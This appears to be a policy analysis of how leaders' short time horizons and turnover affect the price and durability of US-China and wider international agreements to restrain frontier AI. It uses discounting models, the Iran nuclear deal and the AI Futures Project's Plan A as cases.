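| Early spending on verification or specialised AI | The money arrives during its own term | The technology may fail, or may help a restart |

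The delayed start is probably the most attractive of these terms and the most dangerous. A pause that begins five years after signing loses little if AGI is 23 years away, but it could easily come too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right. A negotiator who believed those forecasts would have to secure immediate restraint, for which a present-biased government demands the most compensation.

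The payer can have the same problem. Harstad describes it for countries that pay others to conserve natural resources. If a government expects its successors to use up a forest, it has less reason to protect the forest now. A believable promise to pay for conservation next year therefore increases conservation this year as well. The payer is then tempted to promise money for next year, withhold it when the time comes, and promise it again for the year after. Eventually the recipient stops believing the promises and goes back to cutting down trees.

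AI restraint could fail the same way, because closing a frontier programme this year achieves little if the next government will reopen it. A payer could get some restraint for free by credibly promising to reward it later. Setting the money aside in advance would remove most of the temptation to delay payment, but a present-biased payer would want to put that off too.

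## Will the next leader keep the deal?

Suppose the insecure leader receives his payment of 94 on signing, closes a programme worth 827 to his country, and loses office four years later. His successor faces the same 25% hazard and cares just as little about what happens after he leaves. AGI is now six years away, so the programme would be worth 215 to the new leader if he restarted it. The payer has already spent the 94, and the new leader got none of it. He can demand another payment or leave the agreement.

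The table shows what a new leader would ask for at different points, assuming a restarted programme would still reach AGI on the original date.

| Years since signing | Years until AGI | Insecure leader's price | Secure leader's price | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 94 | 518 | 827 |
| 4 | 6 | 215 | 666 | 890 |
| 8 | 2 | 587 | 871 | 961 |

A country that closed its programme might still reach AGI by the original date if its researchers could copy what others had learned in the meantime. If the closure instead delayed AGI by four years, the successor would ask for 94, as his predecessor did.

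A secure successor is a bigger problem for the payer. If a leader with a 5% hazard takes over in year four, she will ask for seven times what the payer originally spent. With an after-office weight of 0.3, the price would rise by only a third, from 314 to 418, when an equally insecure successor replaces the insecure leader.

Paying every new leader eliminates the saving from dealing with insecure ones. If the payer gives each successor his price on the day he takes office, the later payments have an expected cost of 733 in today's terms. Adding the original payment of 94 gives 827, exactly what the patient state would have charged. The totals match because a leader who cares nothing for life after office sells only the benefits that would have arrived during his own time in power, and his successors sell the rest.

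So a payment of 94 secures lasting restraint only if something other than new payments keeps successors in the deal. If every successor restarted the programme, the agreement would have an 8% chance of lasting ten years.

### Leaders who can't run again

Game theorists often use the prisoners' dilemma to study broken promises between countries. Each country gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In a standard example, each country gets a payoff of 3 a year if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. When the same countries face this choice every year, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep both from cheating.

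That threat does not deter a leader in her final year who cares only about her time in office. Cheating brings her 4 instead of 3, and her successor suffers the consequences. Conconi and Sahuguet's *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* models countries that last forever but have leaders with limited terms, which end at different times in different countries. It finds that they can sustain efficient cooperation only if their leaders can seek re-election.

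Leaders who have to win re-election can even find it easier to cooperate than leaders who are certain to stay, because they can lose their jobs as well as the other side's cooperation if they break an agreement. In the discounting formula, a high hazard of losing office always makes a leader care less about the future. But when she faces re-election, the hazard depends on what she does, which gives her a reason to keep the agreement.

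Elections can also work against cooperation. If voters judge leaders mainly on recent performance, two leaders may collude to help each other win, and term limits may then improve cooperation. The model doesn't cover AI, but a similar case could be two presidents announcing a joint AI pause shortly before an election and neglecting it afterwards.

Battaglini and Harstad's model suggests that a president who can't run again might be a better partner for a strict agreement, but Conconi and Sahuguet's suggests that she might be a worse one for carrying it out.

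### Punishing the leader and not the country

Partners can also aim their penalties at one person. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, start from the same payoffs and a common strategy in which a country that cheats once never gets cooperation again. Let δ be the number by which each side multiplies next year's payoff. Cheating brings 4 now and 2 in every later year, while cooperating brings 3 every year, so the countries cooperate only if

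δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

McGillivray and Smith then suppose that partners withhold cooperation only while the leader who cheated stays in power. Citizens can get it back by replacing him. If holding office is worth Ψ (psi) a year to the leader, cheating gains him 1 now and costs him Ψ in every later year. He keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 3 + Ψ)

With Ψ at 10, a δ of 1/11 is enough, so even very impatient leaders can cooperate.

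The citizens must also be willing to remove him. They lose K once when they replace a leader and regain 1 a year, which is worth it only if K is at most δ/(1 − δ). This limit is 1 if δ is 1/2, but only 0.1 if δ is 1/11. So the most impatient countries in the example could cooperate only if their citizens lost very little by replacing a leader.

Personal penalties could matter for AI because the temptation to restart a programme grows as AGI gets closer. McGillivray and Smith consider a year in which the payoff from cheating jumps from 4 to 10. Under the common strategy, cooperation then requires a δ of at least 0.875. The insecure leader's 28% discount rate gives him a δ of 0.76, so he would cheat. If he would also lose an office worth 10 a year by cheating, he would need a δ of only 0.41 and would keep the deal.

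This works only if both countries can easily remove their leaders. If either leader is hard to remove, cooperation is no easier than under the common strategy. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore gain little from it.

McGillivray and Smith expect that when an autocrat breaks an agreement, relations will stay bad until he leaves office. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the Gulf War because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although its policies were much the same. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Smith adds that citizens have less reason to remove a leader if they don't know that the threats against their country depend on him.

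In an AI agreement, the drawback of giving each new leader a fresh start is that a successor could blame the breach on his predecessor, regain the benefits of the agreement and keep the models the country had trained in the meantime. Partners would probably have to make him give up those models first, and it is hard to confirm that no copies remain.

### Does policy change when leaders do?

Foreign policy shifts more when a new leader depends on different supporters from the last one. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) studied this in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, using votes in the United Nations General Assembly. An opposition victory usually replaces the supporting coalition, while a handover within the same party leaves it in place.

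*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the research to four kinds of policy. It covered leadership transitions worldwide from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. On military alliances, UN voting and economic sanctions, democracies tended to be more consistent than other regimes when a leader with a new coalition took over. On trade, a new coalition made change more likely in democracies and other regimes alike. Leeds and Mattes attribute democracies' greater consistency to how they choose leaders and make policy, which gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course.

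Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, also found that turnover makes realignment more likely, especially in non-democracies with small winning coalitions. An autocrat represents the foreign policy interests of a small group of supporters, and his successor often represents a different group.

None of these studies covers payments for giving up a technology. AI restraint is a promise about security, like an alliance, but it also creates winners and losers among companies, as trade policy does. If the trade result is the better guide, a democracy's agreement would be no more likely than an autocracy's to survive the opposition coming to power.

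Democracies also change leaders more often, which matters for a long agreement. At the average rates for 1969 to 1990, a democracy would have about 2.8 new leaders in ten years and an autocracy 1.6. Roughly 70% of the transfers between autocrats in Clague's data were not peaceful handovers within the ruling group, which implies about 1.1 new ruling groups in ten years. If half of the changes in a democracy brought in a new coalition, it would have 1.4 new coalitions in the same period. The democracy would then be the safer partner only if each new coalition was at least a fifth less likely to abandon the agreement than a new ruling group in an autocracy. That seems plausible, but the evidence on alliances and UN votes can't confirm it.

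Mattes (2023) argues in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* that democracies' foreign policies are steadier than people think, even after changes of leader as striking as Obama to Trump to Biden. The best-known exception is also the closest precedent for a long-term agreement to limit a dangerous technology.

### The Iran nuclear deal

On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme and accept more monitoring in exchange for relief from nuclear sanctions (Arms Control Association, *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*, 2023).

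Iran had to carry out much of its side of the deal early. Before the main sanctions relief began in January 2016, it removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. It also accepted limits on enrichment lasting ten to fifteen years.

The American side was easier to reverse. Obama had eighteen months left in office and didn't submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. He lifted many of the sanctions through waivers that the president had to keep renewing. The deal called for the United States to seek permanent repeal of the sanctions laws only after eight years, well after Obama's term ended. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal. They pointed out that Obama would leave office in January 2017 and that many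 of them would stay much longer.

Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew from it in May 2018, although Iran was complying with it, as the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes. He restored American sanctions. European governments stayed in the deal, but many European companies left Iran to avoid being shut out of the American market. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

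In the worked example, the successor of the leader who was paid has reason to leave the deal, but in the Iran deal the payer's successor left, even though Iran had already done its part. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, was in power both when Iran made the deal and when Trump abandoned it. A country that shut its AI programme and shipped its chips abroad in return for yearly payments would take a similar risk.

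The withdrawal doesn't show that Obama bargained with too short a time horizon. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles. He put a lower value than Obama did on what the United States was getting, which would have been a reason to leave even if both presidents discounted the future at the same rate.

The later history also tests McGillivray and Smith's idea. If Iran had treated the breach as Trump's alone, cooperation should have resumed once he left office. Joe Biden reopened diplomacy in 2021, and the European Union led 16 months of talks, but these efforts failed, according to USIP's *Timeline*. Biden also imposed new sanctions, and Iran's programme had grown in the meantime. Iran had another reason for caution, since any deal with Biden might not survive the next president, and Trump did return to office in January 2025. The case also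 doesn't meet the theory's condition that both leaders be easy to replace, because Iranian voters couldn't remove Khamenei.

The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom declared that Iran was violating the 2015 deal, and UN sanctions returned a month later, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Long, fraught timeline of Iran nuclear tensions*. A second war began in February 2026.

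In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that again exchanged nuclear limits for sanctions relief, as Hussain reported in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026). The United States would again waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which favours negotiated limits, argued that the 2015 terms would no longer be enough because Iran's programme had changed fundamentally. Breaking an agreement can thus make it harder to restore, and the same would be true of an AI agreement if AI development advanced while the agreement was suspended.

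The U.S.-Iran memorandum collapsed without any change of president, so safeguards against a successor would not have saved it. American airstrikes resumed less than a month after the signing, according to Times of Oman's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reported that the memorandum expired on August 17 without an extension.

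### Asking the legislature to ratify

If Congress had repealed the sanctions laws in 2015, Trump could not have restored those sanctions simply by letting waivers lapse. Ratification is therefore most useful when it covers both the promise of restraint and the benefits offered in return. But an American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Obama had little chance of getting.

Legislative review is easier for a deal to survive but gives it less protection. Congress has 30 days after receiving an Iran agreement to vote on a resolution of disapproval, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). The 2015 deal survived such a review because its opponents couldn't pass the resolution, but they had made no commitment to the deal and were free to campaign against it.

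Even ratification doesn't make an agreement permanent. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties the Senate had approved, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

Ratification delays the deal and brings the leader who signs it a public fight. If the insecure leader closed his programme on signing but had to wait a year for a vote before being paid, he would want 125 instead of 94, and more if the vote might fail. He would also have to satisfy legislators, some of whom expect to be in office when AGI arrives. In June 2026 Trump said he was willing to send his interim Iran deal to Congress, but lawmakers, including many Republicans, said they knew little about it (The Straits Times, *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal*, 2026). Secrecy makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also gives the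 legislature less reason to defend it later.

### Paying institutions that outlast the leader

A payer could send yearly instalments to a long-lived institution, such as a health service, a university system or a pension fund, which would then lose money if a successor left the deal. Suppose the institution discounts at 3% and wants the programme's full value of 827. Ten yearly payments of 96 would cover that. The insecure leader would value those payments at 321 if he got full credit for them while in office. He would still sign if he counted only 30% of their value.

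Equal payments wouldn't keep the institution's support for long, though. After four years, the remaining payments would be worth 526 to it and the programme 890. An institution that shared fully in the gains from AI would want to restart the programme too, even though it was perfectly patient.

The payments would have to grow as AGI approached. The schedule that keeps a leader from restarting the programme does this by paying 10 a year and then 1,000 in year ten. But that schedule is worth only 94 to the insecure leader, even if he counts all of it. If he counted half, he would want another 47 on signing. The institution would also need enough political power to stop a president who wanted to restart anyway.

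### Putting the money in escrow

With escrow, the payer deposits money with a neutral third party, which releases it once the recipient has complied. This protects the recipient if the payer's next leader refuses to pay. It would have been particularly useful to Iran, which had no such protection when Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal.

Most of the political burden falls on the payer's leader. To guarantee 1,000 in year ten, she would have to deposit 741 now, if the account earned 3%. A president who would gladly promise 1,000 for a successor to pay would be much less willing to find 741 in her own budget. The insecure leader would not be very grateful, since 1,000 that he can't touch for ten years is worth only 61 to him now.

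The account must also be outside both governments' control, because a payer who holds the money can keep it as leverage, whether or not the leader has changed. A draft of the 2026 Iran deal offered gradual sanctions relief and access to frozen assets, according to The Week's *Iran, US on the brink of peace deal but hurdles remain* (2026). In November Trump said the United States didn't need a deal because "we've got their money", as Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reported.

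### Getting the opposition to sign too

An opposition party that signs an agreement will find it harder to denounce later, but it may ask for more than the government. In the example, an opposition leader who was sure to govern next would value the programme at 177 today, nearly twice the insecure incumbent's 94. She would have about a 20% chance of being in power when AGI arrived, compared with his 8%. The two signatures together would cost 271, and later leaders would still have received nothing.

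With a joint signature, the incumbent would have to share the credit with the opposition and would lose a campaign issue. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, incumbents gain from treaties that divide the parties, so they would have little reason to seek one. The opposition might also prefer to wait, win the election and negotiate its own deal. A joint signature seems most likely when both parties fear AGI enough to want restraint without much compensation, or when each expects to govern again soon.

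In an autocracy, the closest substitute might be approval from the ruling party's senior officials, since the next leader will probably be one of them. But a ruler who fears those officials may not want to give them a veto over foreign policy.

### Benefits that end when the country leaves

A successor is more likely to stay in the deal if leaving would mean immediately losing something valuable, such as access to foreign AI models, computing power or military protection. In year four, an insecure successor would stay for benefits worth about 60 a year to him for as long as he remained in office. By year eight he would need 164 a year, and on the eve of AGI, 280. The state, which discounts at 3%, would need only 30 a year then. A leader with a short horizon therefore takes little to buy out early on, but is very hard to keep in the deal with future benefits once AGI is close.

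This safeguard is often attractive to the first leader. He would value 60 a year at about 214 if it started when he signed, well above his price of 94. But he might dislike depending on a foreign power that could cut off his hospitals or his army. A leader who wants to bind her successors, as in Harstad and Kessler's model, might welcome that dependence.

The Iran deal's penalties fell mainly on Iran. If Iran broke the limits, the other parties could restore UN sanctions, but if the United States left, Iran could stop complying but could not impose comparable economic losses. Even the penalty on Iran was weak by 2025, because American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose.

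It isn't clear how much outside pressure can restrain a new leader. *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency* notes that changes in domestic leadership affect foreign policy even after allowing for international factors. That evidence concerns ordinary foreign policy, where abandoning a position may have few consequences, so it doesn't rule out that cutting off a service used by millions could strongly restrain a new leader.

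Unlike cash, access to the payer's newest models would become more valuable as AI improved and the temptation to restart grew. But the payer could offer this access only if it kept developing frontier AI. If both sides had agreed to stop, they would need another benefit whose value rose every year.

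## What do current AI talks and proposals assume about the leaders who would sign?

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any limit on frontier AI that a later leader could break. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for handling AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

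Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said by November 11 that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, published in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but the account includes no agreement on military AI. If only one government describes a commitment, a later leader of the other government can easily deny it existed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

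All of these steps suit leaders with short time horizons. They require leaders to give up almost nothing and bring them credit immediately. Bessent, for example, counted the military agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip. A successor who dislikes the dialogue can stop sending people to it. So we can learn very little from the talks about what either leader would demand in return for AI restraint.

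Their statements about competition are probably a better guide. In September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. His administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. The heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI did announce slowdowns in September, but a company can reverse that decision at any time.

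### Two leaders on different calendars

Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, a little over two years from now, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit until January 2029, so he won't face another new legislature. Ratifying a treaty would still take votes from both parties.

Xi has no fixed date for leaving office. China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi took a third term as party leader after the 2022 Communist Party congress. The next of these five-yearly congresses is due in the second half of 2027 and will choose a new Central Committee, which then appoints the party leader. If Xi faced the average autocrat's 16% chance of leaving office each year, he would have a 71% chance of still governing when Trump leaves. At 5% a year, which may be more realistic for such an established ruler, the chance would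 be 90%.

Trump would therefore put no value on a benefit of 100 due in five years, assuming ordinary impatience of 3% a year and no concern for what happens after he leaves office. On the same assumptions, Xi would value it at 39 if his hazard of losing office is 16% a year and at 67 if it is 5%. Trump would also find it easy to promise China something due after January 2029. Chinese officials can see this, and if they share Yan Xuetong's doubts about American continuity, they will want any American concession delivered within two years.

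The best time for a larger deal might be the year between the party congress and the American election of November 2028. Xi would have settled the party's senior appointments, and Trump would still have time to carry out what he signed. But American candidates would already be campaigning, and each would have to decide whether to promise to keep the deal. This is a guess based on the calendar, since there is no earlier AI deal to check it against.

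### A plan that must outlast the people who sign it

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is much more ambitious than anything in the talks. The post announcing it, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, who co-wrote it, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

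*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes a deal in which the United States and China would find nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI systems at the level of top human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

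| Year | Step in Plan A | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries make the deal | A new presidential term begins in January | The 2027 congress has chosen the leadership |
| 2032–33 | AI advances under the shared ceiling | Election, then a new term | Party congress |
| 2035 | The pause begins | The 2033 term continues | The 2032 congress has chosen the leadership |
| 2036–37 | The pause continues | Election, then a new term | Party congress |
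| 2040 | Development restarts | The 2037 term continues | The 2037 congress has chosen the leadership |

The plan runs through three presidential terms and two Chinese party congresses after the signing. A leader with a hazard of 5% has a 58% chance of lasting the eleven years from the deal to the restart, while a leader with a hazard of 25% has a 6% chance. An American president has no chance, because anyone who signs in 2029 must leave by January 2037. If China's leader had a hazard of 5%, there would still be a 42% chance that neither signer was in office to end the pause.

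The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that the United States has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests. It therefore does not address whether an ordinary president with a four-year term would sign.

On the paper's timeline, though, the president's horizon may hardly matter at the start, because superintelligence would be only a year away. In the worked example with a 13% chance of disaster, the insecure leader would then give up as much as 218 for restraint and the patient state as much as 281, so both would sign.

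The plan's benefits also come sooner than those of a simple ban. In the scenario, the government starts paying every American a yearly dividend of $25,000 in 2033 from the wealth AI creates. Growth is around 85% in 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. That would help a president who signed in 2029 and was seeking re-election. But only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by 2036–37. A president could lose office over that even if voters were much richer, so the plan could raise h for the leaders who have to keep the pause going.

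The plan would deal with unreliable leaders by taking some decisions away from them around 2040. Once people were very confident that AI systems were safe, the systems would get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no later leader could use those to seize power or break the peace. Human governments would still make ordinary policy. This would largely remove the problem of turnover, but the leaders of 2040 would have to agree to it. A ruler who feared a coup might welcome an AI that would block one, but he might also refuse to hand over weapons he sees as his own protection.

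### About even odds of lasting ten years

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its deal to be especially durable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the figure as roughly 48%.

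If the risk is the same every year, a 48% risk over ten years means 6.5% a year. The deal would then have a 68% chance of lasting from 2029 to the start of the pause and a 49% chance of lasting until the restart.

*Introducing Plan A* takes its precedents from arms control. The START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about three decades with a short gap between them, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted less than three years. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but counting one breakdown for the START treaties and one for the Iran deal gives two in about 35 years. That would put the chance of a breakdown within ten years at 44%, close to the AI Futures Project's figure.

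The two cases also failed for different reasons, and New START shows that long-serving leaders can break agreements too when their interests change. A new American president abandoned the Iran deal. The START treaties survived five changes of president, but Vladimir Putin, who had led Russia for most of the previous 23 years, suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine.

If turnover were the only threat, the 48% estimate would imply that each new leader had about a 15% chance of ending the deal. Democratic leaders leave office at an average rate of 28% a year and autocrats at 16%, so one of the two countries would change its leader about 0.44 times a year, while the estimate implies that the deal fails at a rate of 6.5% a year. Wars, cheating and new technology could also end the deal, so the chance for each new leader would have to be below 15%. That seems optimistic for a president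 whose party had campaigned against the deal, but reasonable for a successor from the signer's party.

The same team member puts the chance of a great future at 95% if countries carry out Plan A well for ten years, and 20% if nobody slows down. A 48% risk of breakdown would cut the 95% to about 59%, if a breakdown left the world no better off than if nobody had slowed down. A breakdown could even leave the world worse off, because countries would have kept building chips during the slowdown, so a new race could move faster than the old one. Kokotajlo thinks they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then.

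Plan A proposes to make leaving the deal less rewarding. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres if the deal collapsed, so each would destroy its own before the other could take them.

Suppose this meant that a leader who left the deal would reach AGI in three years instead of one. In the worked example, the value of restarting the programme would then fall from 764 to 452 for an insecure leader, a drop of 41%, compared with 13% for the secure leader and 4% for the patient state. A delay is therefore a strong deterrent for the leaders who are hardest to bind with future payments, but it does much less to stop a secure leader who has decided that AGI is worth having.

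A treaty with no end date, such as the 2025 draft against premature superintelligence, faces the same yearly risk for longer. If making development safe took twenty years and the treaty had a 6.5% chance of failing each year, it would have a 27% chance of lasting that long. It would also impose costs on industry and financial markets from the start. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project would prefer a full halt if it could count on the deal being stable. But Plan A's pause could also continue indefinitely if nobody has found out how to make more powerful systems safe.

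### Friedman's objection

Friedman argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side would have reason to keep. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who stays ahead. The terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to keep complying after its leaders or its relative power have changed.

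Friedman also objects to the scenario treating each government as a single decision-maker. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts, the states and the private owners of data centres. He doubts that Chinese leaders oppose such a deal only because they haven't yet understood the danger. They might understand it fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. They would then require a lot in return for restraint, however long they expected to govern.

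Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. This suits leaders with short horizons, because each small step can bring a benefit while they are still in office. It also limits what either country loses if a successor walks away. But a series of small agreements could easily take until after 2028, and Kokotajlo's median forecast in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year.

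Kokotajlo's account of the deal partly meets the objection. He imagines continuing cooperation rather than a one-time signing, and compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Officials who work together every day could keep a deal running through a change of president. The wartime alliance did survive Franklin Roosevelt's death in April 1945, but it fell apart within a few years of the common enemy's defeat. An AI alliance would be in similar danger if a later leader stopped believing in the threat.

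He also now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to adopt matching rules. This is closer to Friedman's position than the scenario is. Laws that Congress had passed would be harder for the next president to drop than a personal understanding with Xi.

Friedman notes that individual authors give the full plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and the range in the Kokotajlo interview is 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. A reader commenting on the group's announcement warned that if voters become frightened of AI, a presidential candidate may find it easier to promise a government takeover of the AI companies than a complicated agreement with China.

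### What the formal models leave out

Models of an AI race usually have countries as players, not leaders who eventually leave office. Roussel and colleagues suggest that later work could add the American election cycle.

Adding it could change the result a great deal, depending on when the harm arrives. Take the 15% risk of catastrophe in their model, and suppose that AGI brings its benefits immediately but that any catastrophe comes five years later. Setting aside the rival for a moment, a decision-maker with discount rate r would stop if the loss from a catastrophe were more than

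exp(5r)/0.15

times the benefit. For the patient state, which discounts at 3%, the loss must be 7.7 times the benefit. For the insecure leader, who discounts at 28%, it must be 27 times. A president who was certain to leave office between the two dates, and who didn't care what happened afterwards, would never stop.

If the danger came first, perhaps because the race caused a serious accident, and the benefits took another five years, the order would reverse. The state would stop racing when the danger was 5.7 times the benefit, and the insecure leader when it was only 1.6 times. So elections could make a race more or less likely, and a model would have to include the timing of each payoff to predict which.

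An election also affects what the rival expects. In the autumn of 2028, a Chinese leader who was willing to match an American pause might start preparing to race if a leading presidential candidate had promised to end the pause. American officials who noticed would then have a reason to race no matter who won the election.

How long leaders expect to stay in office would probably change Tan's result less. In his model, each side deploys AGI because waiting gives no protection against the other side's mistakes. A leader who expects to leave soon values the prize less, but still prefers it to nothing. Expecting to leave soon would change the choice only if racing had an immediate downside, such as public anger over job losses, or if deploying AGI affected the leader's own chance of staying in power.

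### Signing for posterity

Some people who want a deal hope that a president who can't run again would sign one to secure his place in history. In this report's terms, they hope that his after-office weight, θ, is well above zero.

For a president who leaves office in just over two years, the loss from giving up the frontier programme depends almost entirely on whether AGI arrives before he goes. The figures below use the worked example, with ordinary impatience of 3%, no risk of disaster and no chance that he loses office early.

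| AGI arrives in | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Three years | 21 | 113 | 297 | 943 |

If AGI is three years away, caring about his legacy raises this president's price, because he would like to be remembered for winning the race and would lose that chance by giving up the programme. Legacy favours a deal only if he thinks AGI would do more harm than good. With the worked example's risk of disaster, a president with a θ of zero would still want 21 to stop, because the disaster would come after he had left office. With a θ of 8%, he would stop without payment. If he saw no danger, the same θ would raise his price from 21 to 94.

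The argument therefore depends mostly on what the president believes about the technology. Trump's public statements in 2026 suggest that he cares about beating China and sees less need to slow down, so a stronger concern for his legacy could easily make him less willing to sign. A serious incident could change his mind, and concern for his legacy would then make that change matter more, because it would give him a reason to care about dangers after 2029.

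A president also gets credit on the day he signs, even if he doesn't care about posterity. If AGI is expected after he leaves office and his price is only 21, the credit from a successful summit might be enough to cover it. But a summit that produces a hotline and a statement about human control earns much of the same credit without closing anything and is far easier to arrange, so a president who wanted only that credit would have little reason to go further.

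A president who cares about how historians will judge him in twenty years should also care whether the deal lasts. If he thought he would get credit only for an agreement that held for ten years, the AI Futures Project's estimate would roughly halve the credit he could expect. That would give him good reason to accept a smaller deal that the Senate would approve, or one that the other party's leading candidate would promise to keep. A president who acts alone risks what happened to Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump withdrew from in 2018.

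### What smaller states would be signing up to

In Plan A, the United States and China make the deal and other countries join later. *Introducing Plan A* describes these later members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI later creates. The post presents these benefits as a nice gesture, since no other country could do much with AI by itself.

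Most of these governments have no frontier programme to close, so they would give up very little and their reservation prices should be low. A few could ask for much more. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage, and expects them to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The Netherlands, for example, has the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

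An insecure leader would care much more about the access than about the later share of the wealth. Suppose a small country is promised 100 in eleven years, and the deal has a 6.5% chance of failing each year. The promise is worth about 35 to a patient state and about 2 to an insecure leader. He might trade all of it for a modest payment now, and his country would lose most of what the deal was supposed to bring.

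A Mongolian prime minister who agreed to host American data centres would get construction jobs and a prominent opening ceremony. A later government would have those data centres on its soil when the deal collapsed, with the United States about to destroy them and China perhaps trying to seize them first. Friedman complains that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada merely as convenient locations, and he thinks that facilities built to be easy to destroy could tempt one side to attack early. A Mongolian leader who expected to leave office before the deal collapsed might still accept it.

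Smaller states would also depend on two foreign governments that could each change course. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes, which would make countries hesitate to sign. The lack of a procedure would matter most to the weakest members. If a new American president cut off a small country's access to AI systems, its government could not vote against the decision or impose a comparable penalty. It could protect itself by asking for benefits that nobody can switch off, such as trained staff, power plants or money in escrow.
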